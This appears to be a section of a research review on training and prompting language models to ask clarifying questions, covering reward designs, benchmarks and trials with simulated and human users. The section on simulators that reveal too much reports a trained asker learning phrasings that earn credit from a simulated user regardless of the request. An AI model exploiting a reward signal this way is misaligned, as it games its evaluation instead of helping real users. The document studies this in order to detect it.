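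If the frozen copy gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.45 before the reply and 0.9 after the user specifies 2019, the gain is log 2, or 0.69, which adds 0.21 to the reward. If the model asks for "more context" and the user just repeats the question, the probability barely changes and the gain is close to 0. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can add at most 0.6 to the reward and subtract at most 0.15.

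The timing bonus depends on the dataset's ambiguity label.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares dialogues that start from the same question. A dialogue's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

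Training makes the outputs in dialogues with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose three of the five dialogues about an ambiguous question include a clarifying question and end with the right answer, and each earns a reward of 1.3 before information gain is added. The other two guess wrongly and earn −0.3 each. The average reward is 0.66 and the standard deviation is about 0.78, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +0.8 and −1.2.

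Only differences within a group matter. Asking earns a bonus 0.6 higher than not asking on an ambiguous question and 0.3 lower on a clear one, so the bonus penalises under-asking twice as heavily as over-asking. CIGAsk normalises information gain separately, by comparing questions with one another, and applies it only where the model asked, whereas the timing bonus and answer score apply to the whole dialogue.

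### Why the scoring model is frozen

Using a frozen model to calculate the information gain keeps the scoring standard constant during training. If the model being trained calculated it instead, the reward for the same question would change as the model's predictions shifted, and could rise without the question becoming more useful.

Li and colleagues tested this by using the current model as the scorer instead. The answer score on PACIFIC fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and selectivity fell from 61 points to 13.5. The score for answers that followed a question fell from 0.768 to 0.359.

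Freezing isn't always necessary, however. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of other agents, using a similar reward that the model under training calculated itself. The average reward rose steadily, and the average success rate of five agents on customer-service tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The simulated user in training revealed details only in response to specific questions, so the model couldn't earn rewards with generic ones. It may also have helped that this model only asked questions and didn't have to complete the tasks itself.

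### Results on PACIFIC

The first three rows of the table use Qwen2.5 7B. The ReAct prompt has the model reason before it chooses whether to ask or answer.

| Method | Answer score | Asks on ambiguous | Asks on clear | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.312 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| ReAct prompt | 0.481 | 33% | 41% | −8 points |
| SFT | 0.581 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.673 | 54% | 18% | 36 points |
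| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.795 | 87% | 26% | 61 points |
| CIGAsk, Zephyr 7B | 0.709 | 71% | 4% | 67 points |
| CIGAsk, Gemma 2 9B | 0.774 | 81% | 3% | 78 points |

CIGAsk made Qwen2.5 7B far more selective than the prompt did, but the model still asked many needless questions. It asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions in PACIFIC, and because only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, about three in five of its clarifying questions were needless. For Gemma, the share was about one in six. Gemma's answer score was still slightly lower, perhaps because that score doesn't penalize needless questions.

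Surprisingly, the supervised model never asked, even though it had trained on clarification dialogues. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on 250 PACIFIC conversations was enough for a model to choose correctly between asking and answering 93% of the time. Li and colleagues' result therefore reflects their particular starting model more than supervised training in general. Their model may have given asking a modest probability, such as 30%, on ambiguous questions. It would then never ask if the test always selected the most likely action, but it would sometimes ask in the randomly sampled dialogues used for RL, so the rewards could reinforce asking.

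The comparison with ACT is also uneven. Li and colleagues report 0.709 for CIGAsk on Zephyr and 0.681 for ACT, but the ACT figure matches the version trained on only 250 conversations, while CIGAsk had more than 15,000 PACIFIC training questions available.

### Which rewards mattered

Li and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 7B without the information gain reward, the timing bonus or both.

| Rewards added to the answer score | Answer score | Asks on ambiguous | Asks on clear | Selectivity |
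|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 points |
| Timing bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 points |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 points |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 points |

Nearly all the selectivity came from the timing bonus. Rewarding the model only for good answers barely taught it to ask, even though asking led to better answers. Information gain improved the questions. Without it, the score for answers that followed a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700, and almost to zero with the 3B model.

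CIGAsk's success depends on human labels because the bonus requires someone to have marked every training question as ambiguous or clear. The model therefore learns the annotators' standard, much as a fine-tuned model does. When there are no labels, Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from variation among sampled answers, but the results for those methods show that such estimates can be poor.

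Each result also comes from a single training run, which makes small differences hard to trust. Changing the timing bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score by about 0.09, more than removing the bonus did. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or results vary a lot between runs. The large effect of the timing bonus on selectivity is easier to trust, because selectivity stayed above 50 points at all three settings.

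The results also depend on the simulated user. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 7B made little difference, but with Qwen2.5 3B, selectivity fell to 33 points. In a check of eight dialogues, the 3B simulator stated the intent correctly only once. For example, when asked which expense it meant, it answered research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. Even the better simulators are more cooperative than many real users.

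Li and colleagues also checked whether CIGAsk had harmed the model's general question answering. They used 500 questions from each of two datasets not used in training, one of trivia questions and one of searches. The model scored 56.2 on trivia and 25.9 on searches, slightly above the original model's 54.0 and 25.1. When allowed to ask clarifying questions, it did so on 5.6% of the trivia questions and 9.4% of the searches, which the researchers see as evidence that it doesn't over-ask. But it may ask too rarely, because the searches come from Natural Questions, where estimates of the share of ambiguous questions range from about an eighth to over half.

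### A task where supervised training did better

Khebour and Krishnaswamy found a different pattern. In their task, a shopper refers to an item vaguely, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model has to work out which item the shopper means. It has a list of candidates and can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position. A scripted user always replies accurately. The scoring rule is the one described earlier, with a penalty of 0.1 per question.

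The researchers wrote a program that knows the intended item and always asks about the feature that best narrows the list. This gives a target number of questions for each request. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to imitate the program, then used the result as the starting point for three RL methods:

- GRPO compares four complete dialogues for each request and gives every step in a dialogue the same credit.
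- ArCHer trains a second component to estimate the value of each action, and uses those estimates to train the model.
- BACE, the researchers' own method, trains only the small chooser described earlier.

The table shows how often each model answered after exactly the target number of questions. RL results are averages over five runs.

| Method | One question needed | Two needed | Three needed | Average reward |
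|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 0.918 |
| BACE | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 0.940 |

The models trained with GRPO and ArCHer did well when one question was enough, but often stopped asking when more questions were necessary. In one case with eight candidates, both asked about the brand and which side of the scene the item was on, then guessed between the two remaining candidates. The supervised model asked a third question and chose the correct item.

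One bad run accounts for most of GRPO's shortfall on requests that need two questions. Partway through training, the model in that run largely stopped asking second questions. The reported average and spread match what four runs at about 85% and one at about 9% would produce. The shortfall on requests that need three questions is more consistent, but the test includes only 48 such requests.

Decisions were almost identical across BACE's five runs, and over 99% of them followed the rule "keep asking while more than one candidate remains". Hand-written code gives the chooser a running count of the remaining candidates, so a programmer could have written the same rule directly.

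### What could explain the difference

The supervised models were trained on very different data. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model trained on about 54,000 examples, each showing a near-optimal action at one point in a dialogue. A model that asked the target number of questions and got every answer right would earn an average reward of about 0.957. The supervised model already earned 0.938, so RL could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a lot. Li and colleagues' supervised model never asked questions, so RL had far more room to improve it.

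The mix of examples also changed between the two stages of the shopping study. Only about 9% of the real training requests needed more than one question. For supervised training, the researchers added 18,600 synthetic requests so that those needing one, two or three questions were as common as those needing none. RL used only the real requests. Without the synthetic requests, the supervised model's accuracy on a sample of requests needing several questions fell from 88% to 71%. Part of the supervised model's advantage over RL therefore comes from better data.

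The reward doesn't encourage models to stop early. With two candidates left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one more question and then answering correctly earns 0.9. GRPO's problem is more likely how it assigns credit. If a dialogue contains one useful question and one redundant question, GRPO gives both the same credit, and if all four dialogues for a request earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This probably happened often, because the supervised model already handled most requests correctly. GRPO updated the model's weights at most 66 times while working through 11,035 requests.

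CIGAsk gives separate credit to each question and extra reward for asking at the right time, which may be why GRPO worked better there. But the two studies test different decisions. In the shopping task, clear requests come with only one candidate, so the model can tell whether to ask from the length of the list. The hard part is knowing when to stop asking. In PACIFIC, the model has to compare the question with the table and the conversation to find out whether information is missing, and one question is often enough. CIGAsk's timing bonus is the same for one question as for three, so it doesn't reward asking a second.

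## Methods that combine prompting and training

Most studies of clarification compare the scores of a prompted model and a trained one, but the two approaches can also be combined. Prompting can generate the training data, training can teach a model to follow an instruction it would otherwise mishandle, and a small trained component can guide a model while it is in use.

### Turning a prompted procedure into training data

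Kim and colleagues' APA used a model to label its own training questions. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) built a longer labelling procedure from several large models, ran it on about 10,000 requests, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. They also tested the procedure by itself, so we can compare running it on each new request with training a smaller model to imitate it.

The procedure first sends a request, such as "Recommend some coffee shops", to five models. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, using natural logarithms. The request counts as ambiguous if the entropy is at least 0.45. If four answers match and one differs, the entropy is 0.50, so any difference in meaning makes the request count as ambiguous.

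Asking five models catches ambiguity that repeated samples from one model miss. In IN3, a set of instructions for agents, 88% of the requests are vague. Repeated samples from one model flagged 34% of the requests, while the five models flagged 73%.

Next, a reasoning model checks whether the request is missing anything essential. If the result conflicts with the entropy, another model chooses the label. This happened for 52% of the training requests.

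If the decision is to ask, DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions, each about a different missing detail, and simulates a reply to each. The five models then answer the request again using each reply, and the procedure keeps the question that reduces the entropy most.

A clear request takes up to seven model calls: five for answers, one for a judgement and sometimes one for arbitration. An ambiguous request takes up to 25, because the procedure adds three calls to write the questions and replies and 15 for the new answers. The trained model needs one call for any request.

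Llama first learned to copy the procedure's decisions and questions through supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. It was then trained with GRPO, using a reward for outputs that matched the procedure's decision and had the right format. The table shows how often each system correctly decided whether to ask a clarifying question. The ClariLM test is a synthetic set from an earlier clarification project. The first row is calculated from the share of ambiguous requests in each test.

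| System | Calls per request | ClariLM test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | – | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 1 | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 1 | 77.8% | 75.9% | 59.0% |
| CLAIM procedure, run live | Up to 25 | 72.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1 | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT and GRPO | 1 | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

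The trained model beat the procedure used to train it on all three tests, although it is much smaller than the models the procedure uses. Its lead on IN3 is weak evidence that it is better, because it got only two more of the 108 requests right than the procedure did, and a model that always asked for clarification would beat both.

CLAMBER is more informative because half of its requests are clear. The published scores imply that the live procedure asked clarifying questions on 81% of the ambiguous requests and 61% of the clear ones, for a selectivity of 19 points. The trained model asked on 74% of the ambiguous requests and, needlessly, on 44% of the clear ones, for a selectivity of 30 points.

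A fine-tuned model can outdo the procedure that labeled its training data, probably in part because fine-tuning averages out the procedure's mistakes, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this. If the procedure wrongly flags 30% of a group of similar clear requests because one of the five models gave an odd answer, a fine-tuned model that always takes the more likely action would never ask about them.

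The trained model's questions also addressed the right missing detail slightly more often than the live procedure's on two of the tests, including CLAMBER (63.7% versus 58.2%). On IN3, the live procedure did better, with 68.4% versus 63.2% for the trained model.

The procedure is hard to recommend as an inference-only method because DeepSeek-V3, one of its five models, did about as well on CLAMBER in a single call and nearly 6 points better on the ClariLM test. The procedure was far more useful for producing labels, and the quality of its steps affected the trained model. When Yang and colleagues trained on labels from the entropy alone or the reasoning model alone, accuracy on CLAMBER was 48.6% and 51.4%, no better than chance. With both signals and the arbitration, it was 62.0%. When they stopped choosing questions by entropy reduction, the share of well-aimed questions on CLAMBER fell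 from 62.3% to 45.0%. Improving the prompted procedure therefore also improves the training data, so the work is still useful if the developer later decides to train a model.

### Training a model to respond to the price of a question

CIGAsk builds the penalty for a needless question into the model's weights, so a developer who wants fewer questions has to train it again. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price in the prompt instead. The assistant receives two numbers with each request: α, the cost of asking a clarifying question, and β, the cost of each word in its final answer. It can answer directly, answer several readings at once, or ask one question before doing either. Its reward is

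reward = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

where accuracy is a word-overlap score from 0 to 100.

In the carryforward example, assume that the two years are equally likely, the model reads the table perfectly, one figure takes one word, and both figures with their years take six. With a penalty of 20 for asking (α) and 0.1 per word (β), guessing earns 49.9 on average, asking earns 79.9 and giving both figures earns 99.4. If β rises to 5, the rewards become 45, 75 and 70, so the model should ask. But on ambiguous PACIFIC questions, forcing an untrained Gemma 2 9B to ask raised its accuracy by only about 10 points, which was too little to offset a penalty of 20.

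To train Gemma, Berant and colleagues ran 192 simulated conversations for each question, with α drawn from 0, 2 and 20 and β from 0.1, 0.7 and 5. They couldn't simply train on the conversations with the highest rewards, because in many of those the model would have guessed correctly by luck. For example, a model that guesses 2019 when the user happens to mean 2019 gets a higher reward than one that asks.

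They therefore averaged the reward for each sequence of actions over all readings of a question, picked the best sequence for each pair of penalties, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. They repeated the process three times. On AmbigQA, the reward on ambiguous questions after one round was 2.0 with averaging and −11.5 without it.

The same question appears in the training data with different prices and different best actions, so the model has to use the prices to fit the examples. The table compares how the trained model and two stronger models, which had the task explained in a prompt, responded to the prices on AmbigQA.

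| Model | Asks when a question costs 0 | 2 | 20 | Gives several answers when a word costs 0.1 | 0.7 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% | 24% | 22% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% | 67% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% | 29% | 15% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose, when it should have asked less often. Gemini 3 Flash moved in the right direction, but it still gave several answers 58% of the time when each word deducted 5 points. On ambiguous questions, the trained Gemma earned an average reward of 6.6, compared with −15.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −19.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, even though both Gemini models gave more accurate answers. On clear questions, where knowing more trivia mattered more, Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 51.8 and Gemma earned 31.4.

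The trained model's rates of asking questions and of giving several answers also fell smoothly as penalties rose when it was tested on penalties it hadn't seen in training. However, the new penalties lay between the trained ones, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the penalty for a question were 100, or if the prompt said only that the user was driving.

The model is also better at adjusting how often it asks than at choosing which questions to drop. When the penalty for asking a question rose from 0 to 20 on PACIFIC, the model made 62% of the changes in asking that would have raised the reward, and 58% of the changes it made were correct. When the penalty per word changed, it made only 14% of the correct changes.

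These results leave open whether prompting alone can control how often a model asks for clarification. The prompted models had to turn bare numbers into a decision, and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "ask only if a wrong answer would cause serious problems", might have worked better. Berant and colleagues also had untrained Gemma reason about the reward for each action, which raised its rewards but barely made it respond to changes in the numbers. Training added finer control, which a developer can adjust in the prompt for each user or device. Prompting and training therefore work together here, because the trained model's behavior depends on the prompt.

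### Training a controller alongside the agent

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) jointly train an agent that carries out the task and a small controller that decides whether to ask a question first. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's chooser played a similar role, but it guided a frozen model. *Asking What Matters* also trains a separate 8-billion-parameter module, CLARITI, to ask the questions in software tasks.

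In CLEAT, a frozen model typically lists up to six missing details, and a template turns each into a question beginning "Could you tell me". The value of a question is

value = (average task score after asking it) − (average task score when the agent continues by itself).

The agent may still ask questions when it continues by itself, so the difference measures only what the controller's question adds. The difference also separates useful questions from those that are only informative. For example, if two flights are with the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose between them.

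To estimate a question's value, the researchers run a conversation to the end five times from the same point, with the same simulated user. The agent continues by itself in two runs, asks a promising question in two, and asks a different question in one. If the agent scores 0 and 1 by itself, and 1 both times after the promising question, that question's estimated value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent later learns to score 1 every time without help, the value falls to 0, even though the answer is as informative as before. The controller therefore has to keep learning as the agent improves.

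The same runs train both the controller and the agent. The controller learns to predict the value of each question, and RL reinforces the agent's behaviour in runs that score above the average for continuing without asking. The controller's predictions then help choose which questions to try in the next round. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent proceed.

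Huang and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3 4B, and it had the best average score in all ten settings. In six of those settings, they also removed the controller after training and let the agent choose from the same list of questions. The table compares the results with the untrained model and with the best of the other methods in the study.

| Task | Untrained | Best other method | CLEAT, controller removed | CLEAT |
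|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| Turtle puzzles | 18.0 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 35.0 |
| Retail service | 20.9 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| False premises | 57.2 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 61.3 |

Removing the controller lowered the scores by 0.4 to 6.1 points. Without it, the agent kept about 90% of its improvement over the untrained model on travel, puzzles and telecom, but less than half on airline service and false premises. The list of questions doesn't explain the remaining improvement, at least on travel, where giving the list to the untrained model raised its score only to 28.4.

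Without the controller, though, the agent clearly beat the best other method only on travel. On airline service it lost to Intent-Sim, which leaves the weights unchanged. In some settings the agent got most of its ability from training, while in others the help it received during use put it ahead.

The controller also affected what the agent learned. When Huang and colleagues kept the controller after training but stopped it from choosing which questions to try during training, scores fell by 2.0 to 8.3 points. In five of the six settings, this drop was larger than the one from removing the controller after training. Choosing the training questions by information gain instead of predicted value gave lower scores on all six tasks. On airline service, the score was 23.3, slightly worse than with no training.

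In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-4o failed to fix a model's weak answers after clarification, but supplying reasoning at the time of use improved them substantially. The supplied reasoning may give away part of the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model could have produced that answer unaided.

Huang and colleagues didn't test CLEAT by training only a controller for an untrained agent, which would best separate the controller's contribution from that of training the agent. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement a developer could get without changing the agent's weights. Such a controller would have to learn from the untrained agent's own runs, because a question that helps the trained agent may be useless to one that can't use the reply.

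## Robustness on new domains, new users and stronger models

Most of the trained models described so far were tested on requests much like those in their training data. In practice, requests may cover new subjects, and people may not answer a model's questions the way a simulator does. Even a trained model that still performs well under these conditions can become unnecessary if newer general models do as well with only a prompt.

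### New kinds of data

ClariEdge's tests in banking and telecommunications covered new subjects, but the researchers made the questions the same way as before. A harder test would also change how the ambiguity arises.

*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola et al., 2026) presents such a test, called AmbiTab. It combines six datasets of requests that a model has to turn into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, "list the top earners" doesn't specify how many people to list or what counts as earnings.

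In AmbiTab, Qwen3-8B asks a simulated user questions. A 30-billion-parameter coding model then reads the conversation and writes an SQL query, which a program runs to check the result. The coding model never changes, so any improvement after training has to come from the conversation.

This design also shows how much questions could help. On the AmbiTab-Bird dataset, the solver succeeded on 26.3% of requests with no questions, 66.7% after questions from the untrained asker, and 86.2% after a script asked about every known ambiguity. On AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact, the script raised success only from about 8% to 10%, because most queries were too hard for the solver even after clarification.

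The researchers trained the asker with RL on 537 requests from AmbiTab-Bird. If p is the share of questions that uncover a new ambiguity (precision) and r is the share of ambiguities uncovered (recall), then

reward = 2pr / (p + r).

Suppose a request has two ambiguities. Two questions that settle both get a reward of 1. Four questions that settle both get 0.67, because half of them were unnecessary, and one question that settles only one ambiguity also gets 0.67. The reward doesn't depend on the solver, so a weak solver doesn't lower the reward for a good question.

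| Dataset | What is missing | Success before training | Success after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | Details removed by rewriting | 59.5% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 83.4% |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | Background hints about the database | 69.0% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 79.3% |
| AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact | Details of complex queries | 9.7% | 9.7% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| AmbiTab-Ambrosia | The meaning of ambiguous wording | 35.0% | 37.3% | 71.7% | 81.8% |
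| AmbiTab-AmbiQT | Which of two similar columns to use | 56.3% | 59.4% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| AmbiTab-TACO | Which table or value to use | 72.8% | 77.0% | 85.1% | 89.8% |

Ghoroghchian and colleagues treat the first two datasets as familiar, since both come from the SQL benchmark BIRD, and the other four as new. Success rose by 12.4 and 3.2 points on the familiar pair and by 0 to 4.2 points on the rest. But the asker was trained only on AmbiTab-Bird, and its gain on the other familiar dataset was no bigger than its gains on some of the new ones. How the researchers had created the ambiguity apparently mattered more than where the databases came from.

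Part of the drop reflects differences in how much room there was to improve. AmbiTab-Bird contains mostly requests that a small model got wrong without clarification and right with it, so good questions are bound to help there. Recall is a fairer measure, and it shows that the skill transferred in a weaker form: training closed about half of the gap to full recall on AmbiTab-Bird, and between 16% and 36% of it on the other five. These results come from a single training run, which the researchers monitored using the AmbiTab-Bird test requests, and this may inflate the 12.4-point gain.

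### A better prompt or more training

An appendix to the same study compares three prompts for the untrained asker. The direct prompt tells it to ask about anything unclear. The other two have it list every potentially ambiguous term first. The chat version shows the asker the conversation as ordinary messages, while the ledger version shows it lists of what the user has and hasn't resolved and has it continue while anything is unresolved. The training used the ledger version.

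Average success across the six datasets was 49.5% with the direct prompt, 52.3% with the chat checklist and 52.2% with the ledger. The 2.8-point spread is smaller than the average 4.2-point gain from training, but the two figures cover slightly different requests because the prompt comparison includes training requests from two datasets. The four new datasets allow a cleaner comparison, and the table shows the averages of their published results.

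| Asker on the four new datasets | Precision | Recall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct prompt | 61% | 61% | 43.1% |
| Untrained, chat checklist | 52% | 68% | 44.0% |
| Untrained, ledger checklist | 26% | 68% | 43.5% |
| Trained, ledger checklist | 29% | 75% | 45.9% |

On new data, training raised success by 2.4 points over the same prompt without training and by 1.8 points over the best prompt. Success differed by 0.9 points between prompts. Training improved success more than the choice of prompt did, but both effects were small.

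The prompt affected wasted questions far more than training did. Switching from the ledger to the direct prompt raised precision by 35 points, while training raised it by 3. The untrained asker with the direct prompt might have earned a higher reward than the trained asker. Applying the reward formula to the averages gives 0.61 for the untrained asker and 0.42 for the trained one, but this comparison is rough because the real reward applies to each conversation separately. Repeating the training with one of the other prompts would be worthwhile.

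The trained asker also doesn't seem to have learned when to stop. AmbiTab lets the asker ask two more questions than there are ambiguities. Every request in AmbiTab-Ambrosia and AmbiTab-AmbiQT has one ambiguity, so the limit is three questions. On both datasets, precision is almost exactly a third of recall before and after training, so the asker nearly always used all three questions when it found the ambiguity. Nobody could set this limit outside the test, because the number of ambiguities would be unknown. Clear requests skipped the asker, so the results also don't measure how often it would ask needless questions about them.

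### Simulators that reveal too much

A model trained with RL learns whatever earns rewards from its simulated user, including behavior that wouldn't work on a person. Suppose a simulator can see the correct query and answers "Is there anything else I should know?" by naming the right column. The model would learn to ask everyone that question, but a real user, who has probably never seen the column names, would say no.

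Ghoroghchian and colleagues call this oracle leakage ("oracle" is their term for the simulated user) and define it as

leakage = success with the actual simulator − success with a perfect one.

A perfect simulator reveals exactly what a real user would in reply to each question. Nobody has one, so the researchers look for signs of leakage instead. They divide the simulator into a matcher, which decides which ambiguities a question addresses, and a responder, which writes the reply. They then run several tests:

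- To test the responder, they compare success using its replies with success using exact, prewritten ones. Higher success with the responder suggests that its replies give too much away.
- To test the matcher, they show the asker a different request from the one the simulated user has in mind. Most of the credit that its questions then earn is undeserved.
- They also use a script that asks only generic questions. It should get no credit at all.
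- Another script asks about every ambiguity, which shows how much extra help the responder gives when the questions are already complete.

The responder test estimates leakage well only if the matcher is good. The researchers prove that the test's error is at most the total variation distance between conversations with the actual matcher and conversations with a perfect one. This distance is 0 if both matchers produce the same conversations equally often and 1 if they never produce the same conversation.

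Two ordinary language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B, gave very different results as simulators. On AmbiTab-Bird, recall from generic questions was 7.8% with Qwen and 74.1% with Gemma. On AmbiTab-AmbiQT, questions about the wrong request scored 9.9% with Qwen and 70.9% with Gemma. The untrained asker's success on the right request was 57.7% with Qwen and 69.3% with Gemma. A developer who tested only with Gemma would probably overestimate the asker, though the researchers didn't measure how much of the difference leakage caused.

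Letting the responder see the correct query made results worse, raising the responder measure by up to 7.1 points and the measure for complete questions by up to 10.4. AmbiTab-TACO showed no clear change.

The evidence that training makes a model exploit leaks is mixed. The main asker trained with a simple program that returns prewritten replies, so its gains can't come from a responder that reveals too much. With Qwen as the user, the responder measure was lower for the trained asker than for the untrained one on all five datasets. But with Gemma as the user, on four of the five datasets, questions about the wrong request earned more credit after training, rising from 70.9% to 82.0% on AmbiTab-AmbiQT. The asker had learned phrasings that earn credit from Gemma whatever the request, even though it had never trained with Gemma.

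The researchers also trained an asker with Qwen as the user, rewarding the asker only when the final SQL was correct. This asker scored higher than the main asker on the responder measure in nine of ten comparisons, but only one difference was statistically clear, and the comparison chosen in advance showed no clear difference.

### Do simulated users predict real ones?

Even a simulator that never leaks can behave unlike a person. Two 2026 studies checked this by replacing the simulator with people in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests.

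In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, which they chose so that success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

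With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% that this choice of tasks implies for simulated customers. But at each level of difficulty, the simulated and human results differed by an average of 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

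Some of this gap is a statistical artefact. The researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and a task that failed all five would probably succeed sometimes in further runs with the same simulator. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between groups of people, who did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

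In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were wordier and more polite. Only 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return.

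More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini with a more lifelike persona based on their findings, it matched people better on some measures but worse overall.

One result in favor of simulated users comes from *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents. Annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulator that sounds like a person may still not predict how well an agent will do with real people.

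None of these studies tested a model trained to clarify. The simulators used to train such models are usually told to withhold information until the model asks for it, so they are unlikely to reveal everything at once like Zhou and colleagues' simulators. They may still be too patient and too precise. ClarifyMT-Bench showed that prompted models also struggle with difficult users. However, a trained model may have adapted to one simulator's habits, whereas the simulator mainly distorts a prompted model's test scores, unless the developer also used it to tune the prompt.

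### A trial with people

The best evidence that training with simulated users can carry over to real people comes from a preregistered trial in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the final description. In simulation, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details and the original model 27.7%. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

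In the trial, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs with an image generator. They wrote their own requests, then answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered fewer questions per picture (2.81 on average, compared with 4.90 for the original model) and got better results. Answering questions raised the image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

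The trained model's lead in similarity was smaller with people (0.014 to 0.034, depending on the measure and the conditions) than with simulated users (0.040 to 0.195). This may be partly because participants wrote long first requests, with a median of 74 words, which left less to ask about. Each exchange was also more work, because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers 17 words longer. Even so, each picture took less time on average with the trained assistant, 440 seconds compared with 534.

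Training with a more realistic simulator didn't clearly help. The researchers trained another version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point. When they tested both versions with impatient simulated users, the one trained with patient users recovered slightly more details (69.1% versus 65.9%).

The trial covered only image generation and compared the trained model only with the same model without training. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap. The assistant also asked a question on every turn until the participant stopped it, so the trial tested what to ask but not when to ask.

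### Will stronger models make special training unnecessary?

One argument for prompting a general model instead of fine-tuning a small one is that the prompted model will improve with each release, while the fine-tuned model will stay as it is. To notice that a request is ambiguous, a model has to understand the request and the situation, and general models keep getting better at both. They also follow instructions more reliably, so an instruction about when to ask for clarification should work better each year.

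Asking clarifying questions may be a separate habit that doesn't improve with general ability alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, asked too often on ClariEdge, and small models beat it even though it is far more capable.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested frontier models on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in SQL. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that an agent can't look up or reasonably guess. For example, a task might be to count "quick pit stops" when "quick" is undefined. The agent can question a simulated colleague, which supplies the needed detail if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

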